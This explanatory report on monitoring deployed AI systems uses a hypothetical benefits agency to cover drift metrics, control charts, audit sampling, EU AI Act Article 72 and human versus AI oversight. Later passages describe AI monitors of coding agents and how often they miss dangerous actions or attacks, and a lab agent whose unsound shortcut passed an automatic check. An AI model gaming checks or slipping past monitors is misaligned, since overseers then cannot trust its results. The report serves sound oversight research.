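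Extending storage after a complaint does not help trace errors that nobody complains about. To trace those, the agency could keep complete records for a random sample of decisions and brief entries for the rest, much as Solozobov distinguishes lightweight, sampled and full records. A 5% sample would cover 500 decisions a month, about ten of them wrong, and would include overpayments in proportion to how often they occur. Data protection law would require the agency to justify keeping full files on one claimant in twenty for longer than six months.

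## Measuring whether the system is still inside its boundary conditions

Before the benefits agency bought its model, the vendor tested it and found that 2% of its decisions were wrong. That figure came from a particular set of claims, under that year's benefit rules, with staff using the output in a particular way. If any of these conditions changes, the error rate may change too. A caseworker sees too few claims to notice a change in the error rate, so checking for one falls to what Gaube and colleagues call the systemic layer.

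### How organisations write the conditions down

Engineers who build self-driving vehicles write down an *operational design domain*. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines this in its standard J3016 as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to operate, including geography, weather, time of day and type of road. One domain might be motorways in a single region, in daylight, without snow, at up to 100 kilometres an hour. The car can check most of this with its own sensors, map and clock. If it is about to leave the domain, a highly automated car has to reach a safe stop by itself, while a less automated one may ask a driver to take over. A car can still drive badly inside its domain, as Waymo's driverless taxis did when they illegally passed stopped school buses on streets where the company had cleared them to operate.

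Medical device makers write an *intended-use statement* describing what the device does, which condition and patients it is for, and how its results are used in care. For example, software might be intended to flag adult brain scans with suspected bleeding so that a radiologist reads them sooner. A hospital that lets the software clear scans without a radiologist is going beyond the intended use, even if every scan is of an adult. The software can't detect this because the image doesn't show who will read the result. The AI Act follows this approach by requiring providers of high-risk systems to state an intended purpose.

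Writing the conditions down is harder than it looks. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, listed certifying the settings in which a system works well as a problem that still needed technical innovation. The agency's approval document could nevertheless contain conditions like these:

| Written condition | Example of a departure | What the agency can measure |
|---|---|---|
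| Claims resemble those in the vendor's test | Unfamiliar input: a claimant has earnings in three currencies | How far each claim lies from the test claims |
| About 10% of claimants have irregular earnings | Shifted inputs: the share doubles | The share of claims in each group |
| The benefit rules are those of 1 January | Changed link: a gift from a relative no longer counts as income | The error rate among audited decisions |
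| The score decides eligibility for one benefit | Changed use: the fraud team investigates people with low scores | Who receives the scores and what they do with them |

Measuring the error rate usually costs the most, because somebody has to work out the correct decision for every audited claim.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Software can flag an unfamiliar case by turning each case into a list of numbers and measuring its distance from the reference cases. The distance has to account for combinations of features. For example, claimants aged 19 are common and so are claimants with three children, but a 19-year-old claimant with three children is unusual.

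In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried this with past chest X-rays and two commercial AI products at two NHS trusts. Most of the outliers were images with quality problems that staff could fix. The number of outliers is less informative, because the threshold was close to the 90th percentile, so somewhat under a tenth of the images would exceed it almost regardless of their quality. The team could report these results for only one trust, because the platform kept its raw monitoring data for 30 days and they extracted the other trust's data too late. They did not measure whether the products made more mistakes on the outliers. Several members of the team work for the company that sells the platform.

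The familiarity of a case is not a reliable guide to how well a model will handle it. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, therefore compared a commercial detector of brain haemorrhage with a group of independent models running on the same scans. They used the level of agreement as a measure of confidence and tested this measure on 2,919 imaging studies. A hospital could do this without access to the product's internals. But if the models learned from similar data, they may make the same mistake, and their agreement will then be misleading.

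### Shifted inputs

A doubling of claims from people with irregular earnings may be unusual, even though a single such claim is not. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three kinds of change in a population. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. In *label shift*, the mix of correct answers changes, as when more patients have flu in winter but flu looks the same as before. In *concept drift*, the correct answer for the same input changes.

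A common measure of shifted inputs is the *population stability index* (PSI), which credit scorers use widely. An analyst sorts the cases into groups, compares each group's current share with its share in a reference period, and adds up the results:

*PSI = sum over groups of (current share − reference share) × ln(current share ÷ reference share)*

At the benefits agency, the calculation might look like this:

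| Claimant's earnings | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
| Regular | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| Irregular | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.081 |

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, gives 0.2 as the standard industry threshold for an alarm, and *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, a guide for smaller medical AI companies, suggests 0.25. The agency's 0.08 is well below both, so no alarm has gone off, but errors could still have risen by half. Suppose the model is wrong on 11% of claims with irregular earnings and on 1% of all others. As the share of claims with irregular earnings rose from 10% to 20%, the overall error rate rose from 2% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11%) to 3% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11%), or from 200 to 300 errors a month.

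Monitoring can also raise an alarm when a shift in the data has little effect on the model's predictions. If the share of people who apply online rises from 50% to 75%, the PSI is 0.27, even if the model doesn't use that information. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that such tests are independent of the model's performance and can lead to unnecessary retraining. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health-care organisation, was using a model to predict which chronic patients would need hospital care when its monitoring detected a shift in the values of one blood test in mid-2023. The model gave that blood test little weight, so the shift was unlikely to affect its predictions much.

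Small samples also cause false alarms. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data in which nothing had changed, using ten groups for each input and a threshold of 0.2. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. This is roughly as expected, because with ten groups and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the number of cases, which is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200. A regional office with 50 claims a day should therefore calculate the index weekly or monthly.

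Singh also tested other detectors, but those results are harder to rely on. Singh says a statistical correction substantially reduced their false alarms, yet the detailed counts are the same with and without it.

### A changed link between inputs and answers

When a new rule stops counting gifts from relatives as income, claims look the same as before and the PSI doesn't change. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) simulated such changes halfway through streams of 20,000 cases. A detector that monitored only the inputs missed every change in the link between inputs and answers. Detectors that monitored the model's mistakes caught many of these changes, but they also raised alarms when only the inputs had shifted, so an alarm didn't show which kind of change had occurred.

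The repair depends on whether the rule or only the inputs changed. In one of Oda's simulations, the rule changed, and retraining raised accuracy from 60% to 86%. In another, only the inputs shifted, and retraining used 2,000 cases with known answers but raised accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points.

For the agency, the most direct measurement is to audit a random sample of decisions every month and plot the share of errors on a *control chart*. Factories have long used such charts to tell a real change in quality from ordinary variation. The upper limit usually lies three standard deviations, or three sigma, above the normal error rate:

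*Upper limit = p + 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

Here *p* is the normal error rate and *n* is the number of audited cases. With *p* at 2% and 300 cases, the limit is 4.4%, or 13.3 errors, so the agency investigates if it finds 14 or more. The exact binomial probabilities for an increase to 3% are as follows:

| Audited cases a month | Errors that trigger an alarm | Monthly chance of a false alarm at 2% | Monthly chance of an alarm at 3% | Average wait for an alarm at 3% |
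|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 14 or more | 0.3% | 7% | 14 months |
| 3,000 | 84 or more | 0.2% | 75% | 1.3 months |

With 300 audits a month, there is a 41% chance that the chart will show nothing for a year after errors rise by half. In 14 months the model would make about 1,400 extra wrong decisions. With 3,000 audits a month, the agency would probably notice within two months, but it would be checking almost a third of its decisions by hand.

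A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, makes better use of a small sample because it carries evidence over from one month to the next. To detect a rise from 2% to 3%, the agency keeps a running total, adding ln(0.03 ÷ 0.02), or 0.405, for each wrong decision and ln(0.97 ÷ 0.98), or −0.0103, for each correct one. It never lets the total fall below zero. The total tends to fall when 2% of decisions are wrong and to climb when 3% are. If the agency sets the alarm level so that false alarms are as rare as before, the average time to detect the rise with 300 audits a month drops from 14 months to roughly six.

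Luis and colleagues used CUSUM charts to detect whether the odds of the X-ray products reporting each abnormality had doubled or halved, after adjusting for age and sex. They found few such changes. They had no correct answers to compare the outputs with, so stable output doesn't show that the products were right.

### Failures too rare to chart

Some failures are serious even if they almost never happen, such as paying one claimant's benefit into another claimant's account. An audit will probably find none, so the agency has to work out which failure rates that result rules out. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the agency needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If it finds one failure,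 it needs about 47,000 cases in total.

Auditing 30,000 cases would take more than eight years at 300 a month, or ten months at 3,000 a month. The cases must come from the same system under the same conditions. If the vendor releases a new model after five months, the agency can't simply add the old clean cases to the new ones. For failures this rare, it is often more practical to check every payment automatically than to audit, for example by confirming that the account belongs to the claimant.

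The same arithmetic applies to tests of the monitors. Oda's detector, which tracks the inputs and the link separately, made no mistakes in 40 simulated runs. By the rule of three, its error rate could still be as high as 7.5%, and Oda gives a slightly more cautious limit of about 9%.

### When correct answers come late or never

Audits and control charts work only if somebody can find out the correct answer. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that a bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer disputes a charge, and of a loan default only months after lending. Oda found that when the correct answers arrived 1,000 or 2,000 cases late, the detector found changes in the link later by the same number of cases. For this reason, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) considers methods that need correct answers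 better suited to scheduled audits than to real-time monitoring.

Sometimes the system's own decision prevents anyone from checking whether it was right. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. If its model starts refusing good customers, the recorded default rate may not rise, because it covers only the loans the lender makes. Successful intervention can distort the record too. Clalit's nurses follow up patients with a high predicted risk, and if a nurse's visit keeps someone out of hospital, the prediction looks wrong.

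A benefits agency can check its decisions more easily than a lender can, because a trained official can usually establish the right answer from the file. The audit must include refusals that nobody appealed. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes a similar check for software that clears X-rays without a radiologist, in which radiologists report on a random selection of the images it called normal. To get equivalent evidence, a lender would have to accept a random selection of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, and bear the losses. A hospital usually can't withhold care just to check a forecast.

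The agency could also use the earnings figures above to estimate the error rate without new audits. In earlier audits, the model was wrong on 11% of claims with irregular earnings and 1% of the rest. The first group has since doubled, so the agency can calculate a new error rate of 3%. This method, called *reweighting*, assumes that the new claims in the group resemble the old ones. If a faulty data import has made regular salaries look irregular, the 11% may not apply to those claims.

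Leest and colleagues tested how much this matters on a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. They estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. When customers really had become less active, the estimate from reweighting was off by only 0.01. When a simulated data fault had set half the customers' activity to zero, it was off by 0.16, worse than the error of 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed. A different method, which assumes that the data have changed but the customers have not, was off by 0.05 for the data fault and 0.41 for the real change. Modelling both causes together generally gave better estimates, but it requires engineers to be able to observe which data faults have occurred.

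A model's own confidence scores can also be used to estimate its performance. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that such scores tend to be too optimistic, especially when some classes of case are rare, and corrects them class by class.

### How well drift monitoring finds real losses

Models often get worse with time. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but cautions that this is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade. Whether monitoring can detect this degradation without correct answers to compare against is a harder question.

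*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) compares eight monitors, each set to a 10% false alarm rate, on three datasets where performance was known to have fallen. With samples of 50 cases, one monitor detected the loss in 98% of runs on heart-disease records but in only 4% on everyday photographs, which is less often than random alarms at the 10% rate would have. The paper's own monitor, D3M, samples many variants of a model's final layer and measures how often they disagree with the original. It detected the loss in 69% of runs on the heart-disease records, 74% on the photographs and 99% on tissue slides. With samples of ten, no monitor detected the loss in more than 40% of runs on the heart-disease records or the photographs.

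The same paper tests the monitors on hospital records, using a model that predicts death within 14 days. Patients in later years differed from those in 2018, but the model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other monitors. When the model was trained only on patients aged 18 to 52 and then applied to older ones, its performance fell clearly and all the monitors detected it. Large losses from an obvious mismatch therefore seem to be the easier case for the monitors.

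*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) simulates monitoring of a similar model on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The detector, which did not need data on patient outcomes, found shifts when the model moved from community to academic hospitals and when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. It found no shift when two hospitals upgraded another test. It also found none for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, although a 14-day window revealed one in April 2020.

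Some of these shifts came with large drops in model performance for particular groups of patients. Subasri and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives. After the change in one blood test, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. A hospital that tracked only average performance across all patients could miss this drop.

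They also report that updating the model after each detected shift raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the model without updates would have scored at most 0.56, little better than chance. Yet their base model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups they highlight.

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, found a statistically significant match between shifts in the data and changes in performance. They used the records of over 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019 and trained a separate set of models for each year. The match mostly reflects one event, the hospital's move to a new system of diagnosis codes, which everybody knew about in advance. The result is good evidence that such a change can damage a model, but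 weaker evidence that monitoring would catch an unexpected one.

Together, these results support using a shift as a reason to audit, but not as a substitute for the audit. Dolin and colleagues propose that a hospital first test for a shift, then test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance it set beforehand, and finally look for the patients affected. They also cite a review that found a plan for surveillance after deployment in only 9% of AI-based health-care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

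### A change of use without re-approval

Suppose the agency's fraud team discovers the eligibility scores and starts investigating people who score below 0.30. The claims, the model and its 2% error rate on eligibility decisions haven't changed, so neither the PSI nor the control chart will show a change. But nobody has tested whether low scores are related to fraud.

Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* describes several ways a system can move outside the conditions it was approved for while its paperwork stays in order. Staff may defer to a tool meant to support their decisions until it effectively makes them. A company may adopt a model to summarise documents, then use it to rank or screen them. A provider's routine update may change how the system behaves, while the approval still refers to the old version. Erpenbach recommends a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the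 system still shapes the same decision, with the same risk, as when the company approved it. Any update, change of provider or new connection to other software could reopen the approval.

Erpenbach offers no data on how often uses change, but the agency can count some signs of change. It can list which teams and programs retrieve the scores and compare the list with the approval. It can also track how often caseworkers accept the model's recommendation. Luis and colleagues tracked agreement with an AI among four X-ray readers at each of two trusts. Each reader judged 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at one trust and rose at the other. They interpret the rise as a possible sign of growing over-reliance, but without correct answers they couldn't rule out that the readers had learned when the AI was right.

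For public bodies, a change in the model may also raise a legal question. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that US law specify when updating an agency's AI system amounts to amending the rule the system applies. In those cases, the agency would have to go through a new legal process before using the update.

### General-purpose models and agents

Most of these measures compare a system with a reference for one known task. A general-purpose language model has no such reference, because people use it to translate letters, write code and explain benefit rules, in proportions that change daily. Dolin and colleagues leave generative models out of their proposal because they consider monitoring still unsolved even for models that only predict.

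A deployer can make the problem manageable by setting its own narrower boundary. If the agency uses a language model only to answer claimants' questions on 40 topics, it can sort a sample of conversations by topic, calculate a PSI across the topics and count the questions that fit none of them. Staff can grade a random sample of answers as right or wrong and plot the errors on a control chart. They can also put the same few hundred questions to the model every week, which may reveal an update the vendor didn't announce.

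The results apply only to the questions people asked. To show that fewer than 1% of answers are wrong on each topic, the agency needs about 300 error-free answers per topic, or 12,000 in all, and it starts with no evidence on any new topic. Grading answers is also less certain than grading eligibility decisions, because two officials may disagree on whether an incomplete answer is wrong.

An agent's early mistake can lead to situations that nobody tested, because each action affects what the agent encounters next. Limits on which tools it may use are easier to enforce. Software can block every tool that is not on an approved list and count the attempts to use blocked tools, without anyone having to know the correct answer. This catches an agent that tries to query a forbidden database, but not one that uses an approved tool badly, for example by sending a well-written letter to the wrong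 claimant.

### The monitoring duty in Article 72

*Article 72* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the provider must include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation.

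Article 72 prescribes no measure, sample size or alarm threshold. A vendor could audit 300 decisions a month, describe this in its plan, and still take over a year to notice that errors had risen by half. The vendor also depends on the agency, which holds the files needed to work out the correct answers. The article says only that deployers "may" provide data, and it exempts sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement authorities. The Act separately requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions and to inform the provider where relevant. An agency that wants regular audits should therefore write the exchange of data into its contract with the vendor.

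The European Commission was originally supposed to set a binding template for the plan. The 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. According to a Council of the EU document, the change is meant to give providers more flexibility. If the guidance comes out on time, vendors of benefits systems will have three months to use it before the high-risk rules start to apply to them on 2 December 2027.

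Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems* lists Article 72 as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in products such as medical devices. But this monitoring duty will have little practical effect on such AI until the postponed classification rules apply in August 2028.

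## How failures are noticed by monitors, reviewers and affected people

A control chart can show the benefits agency that its error rate has risen from 2% to 3%, but not which of this month's 10,000 decisions are wrong. To find those, the agency needs detectors that check individual cases, such as monitoring software, caseworkers, and claimants who see the wrong salary in a refusal letter. All of them miss some errors and flag some correct decisions.

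### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how well an observer distinguishes a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. Flagging a wrong decision is a *hit*, letting one through is a *miss*, and flagging a correct decision is a *false alarm*.

Suppose the agency installs a monitor that catches 80% of the 200 wrong decisions and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 right ones. It produces 160 hits, 40 misses and 490 false alarms. Staff receive 650 alerts a month, and the share that are real, called the *precision* of the alerts, is about 25%. Precision is low even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%, because right decisions outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1.

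The monitor gives every decision a suspicion score and raises an alert above some threshold, so the agency can have fewer misses if it accepts more false alarms. How good a bargain it gets depends on the monitor's *sensitivity*, or how far apart the scores of right and wrong decisions lie. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the standard measure is:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

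Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For this monitor, *d′* is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. Moving the threshold leaves *d′* unchanged but alters everything the staff see:

| Threshold | Wrong decisions flagged | Right decisions flagged | Alerts a month | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 113 (56%) | 98 (1%) | 211 | 54% |
| Middle | 160 (80%) | 490 (5%) | 650 | 25% |
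| Loose | 190 (95%) | 1,960 (20%) | 2,150 | 9% |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a deployed monitor. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software, and by default it used to ask the user's permission before running commands. In auto mode, a second AI model approves or blocks them in two stages. The first stage is a quick filter instructed to err on the side of blocking. It wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage reasons at more length about whatever the filter flagged. Adding it cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. Anthropic tested on only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

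Precision also falls when the system improves. If the vendor's repairs cut the agency's wrong decisions from 200 to 50 a month, the same monitor at the middle threshold will raise 40 real alerts and about 498 false ones. Staff will then find an error in one of every 13 alerts, down from one in four.

### What the reviewers' workload does to the catch rate

An alert does nothing until somebody reads it and recognises the error. The share of wrong decisions that the agency finally catches is therefore a product:

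*Final catch rate = monitor's hit rate × share of alerts that staff read × share of real alerts they recognise*

At ten minutes each, 650 alerts take 108 hours a month. If reviewers read them all and recognise 80% of the 160 alerts that flag real errors, they catch 128 of the 200 wrong decisions, or 64%. If the agency can spare only 54 hours, they can read half the alerts at the same pace and catch 64 errors, or 32%. If they instead spend five minutes on each of the 650 alerts and recognise only half of the real errors, they catch 80, or 40%. But hurried reviewers may also overturn correct decisions. If they do this for 10% of the false alarms, they introduce 49 new errors.

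Alerts save reviewers time when they identify the specific problem. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated this using public records of payment errors in the main US food-assistance programme. Caseworkers and applicants made those errors, not an AI system, but reviewers face the same problem. A risk score shows only that a case looks doubtful, so the reviewer must search for the error. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking one part of the case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and finds the errors there half the time. An AI flag points to a specific discrepancy, which the reviewer was assumed to have an 80% chance of correcting in five minutes. Under the main assumptions, review by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as review using both scores and flags.

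The simulation estimates how useful a good monitor would be, but it does not show that one exists. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect and that 80% of its flags are correct, and describes generative AI's ability to do this as largely unproven. At the benefits agency, 80% precision would mean 40 false alarms a month instead of 490.

Some errors are omissions that leave nothing to flag. If an applicant never mentions a second job, no document in the file will contradict the application. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information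 from the paper. Combining detectors helps with the rest, but it also combines their false alarms, which Litvak didn't count.

### Experiments with human reviewers

The 80% recognition rate in these examples is generous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research firm paid 1,053 testers to work with the coding agent and approve or refuse its commands. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The AI monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

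Anthropic published this to explain why it was making its own monitor the default. The test also put the humans at a disadvantage, because they had none of their own files at stake and saw one dangerous request among many harmless ones. A benefits reviewer who finds an error in one of every four alerts has more reason to stay attentive. But if the agency's reviewers did as badly as the testers, they would recognise 22 of the 160 real alerts, and the final catch rate would be 11%. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, which suggests that people object more often when asked to judge more at once.

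People also miss errors while looking for them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants easily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, either because they ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the fault or because they misread evidence of it. Reviewers' confidence would therefore be a poor measure of oversight.

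Even expert reviewers can be misled by an AI's mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest experiment on whether overseers stop discrimination, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. About a third had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality,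 and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans, and with the generic AI, participants discriminated against women instead. In a summary, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

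Participants often didn't follow the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. The experiment paid participants according to how their chosen applicants performed and didn't ask them to catch discrimination. Most would have earned more by following either AI completely. Real employers create similar conflicts, and in follow-up interviews participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

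Judges also override algorithms often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports a trial in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations about defendants 70% of the time. But a high override rate is not evidence of good detection. A caseworker who overrode 30% of the agency's decisions at random would catch 60 of the 200 wrong ones but also reverse 2,940 right ones. Good detection means overriding wrong outputs more often than right ones, and an experimenter can measure this only by knowing which outputs are wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the right answer is often disputed in hiring, because a provider may define fairness by a statistical measure while discrimination law looks at the context. Until the right answer is settled, nobody can show that an overseer relied too much on the algorithm.

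### Automation bias, vigilance and skill

Three separate weaknesses cause the misses. One is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can affect someone on the first case of the day, as with the mammograms.

*Loss of vigilance* builds up over time. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more earlier requests. The monitor's rate stayed flat. Tedium may explain some of the decline, and so may a reasonable guess that the next request will be harmless too. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how an AI model acting as a checker responds to that guess. Looking up all nine lines of a draft took 27 minutes and each missed error lost ten hours, so a full check saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contained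 an error. In 96% of reviews, the model checked either every line or none, and it switched from none to all between stated error rates of 2% and 5%. This isn't direct evidence about people, but it shows how a checker that sensibly weighs the time involved could stop checking a system that is wrong 2% of the time, as the agency's is.

Reviewers can't realistically check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to regrade every test themselves, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they focused on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses.

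*Loss of skill* takes longer still. A caseworker who has spent three years only confirming the model's decisions may no longer know the rules on irregular earnings well enough to spot a mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation in 1983. The machine takes over the routine work, so the operator gets less practice but is left with the hardest cases.

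### Why agents are harder to watch

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of AI agents makes all three weaknesses worse. Users have a job to finish and must also supervise the agent, whose requests for approval arrive faster than anyone can think about them. The agent's reasoning, tool calls and results are too long to follow. Developers measure success by speed and completed tasks, and may use people's approvals to train the next model. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training will reward fluent summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and later users will scrutinise even less. They sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of the separate weaknesses, but they present the training loop as a possibility and have not observed it in a deployed agent.

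*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing whether coding agents could do ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the allowed margin and passed the automatic check. A less typical fly would have given a wrong answer. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

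Reviewing agents' steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents were asked which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. An overseer reading 250 words a minute would need almost half an hour to check the answer, which was two city names.

The lead researcher at the laboratory also used a much quicker check, which was to look at a plot of a walking fly's left and right leg tips. The legs move alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong with the data. This check takes seconds, but it misses some errors. For example, Python counts video frames from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame and leave the plot looking normal.

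### Selective review and AI monitors

One reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that nobody needs to watch everything. Software can check every case and pass only the doubtful ones to a person, who then has fewer and more interesting decisions to make. How much work this saves depends on whether the system is uncertain about the right cases, which accuracy figures alone don't show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews a month for a system handling 10,000 cases.

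AI monitors now do parts of this job far better than the people they replace. Besides the controlled experiment, Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack its monitor with synthetic dangerous actions. The monitor missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Because the monitor doesn't read the agent's own explanations, the agent can't talk it into approving something. Its characteristic mistake is to recognise a danger but wrongly conclude that the user consented to it, which happened in most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its earlier test. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

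A human reviewer adds to such a monitor only by catching failures that it misses. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that an AI adviser's errors are largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention, so that even an imperfect adviser makes the pair safer. This can be checked against Anthropic's experiment, in which the testers refused 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked (137 of 937) but only 5% of those it let through (6 of 116). Combining the two would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. These testers were inattentive, and careful reviewers could add more, but the agency shouldn't assume that a second detector will catch what the first one misses.

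Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary, and suggest "guardian agents" that look for signs of failing oversight. But they argue that tools can't restore a reviewer's skill or remove a target that rewards fast approval. They propose that reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors. If the agency adds 20 wrong decisions to the reviewers' alerts each month and they catch 9, it has direct evidence that they recognise roughly half. Most of these measures come from research on other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues don't test them on agents. They also warn that managers could use the monitoring data to judge staff performance.

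The evidence therefore favours AI monitors for frequent, routine checks, where human attention fails soonest, but it doesn't support relying on them for every check. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What only outsiders notice

Monitors and reviewers look at what the organisation has recorded, but a benefits claimant knows things that never reached the file, such as that the "gift" on a bank statement was a loan, or that a missed payment led to an eviction notice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those services belong to technology companies with extensive monitoring, so a benefits agency may well depend more on reports from people.

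| Channel | What it can reveal that internal checks can't | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Individual complaints | Facts missing from the file; harm that follows the decision | Errors in the person's favour; errors the person can't recognise |
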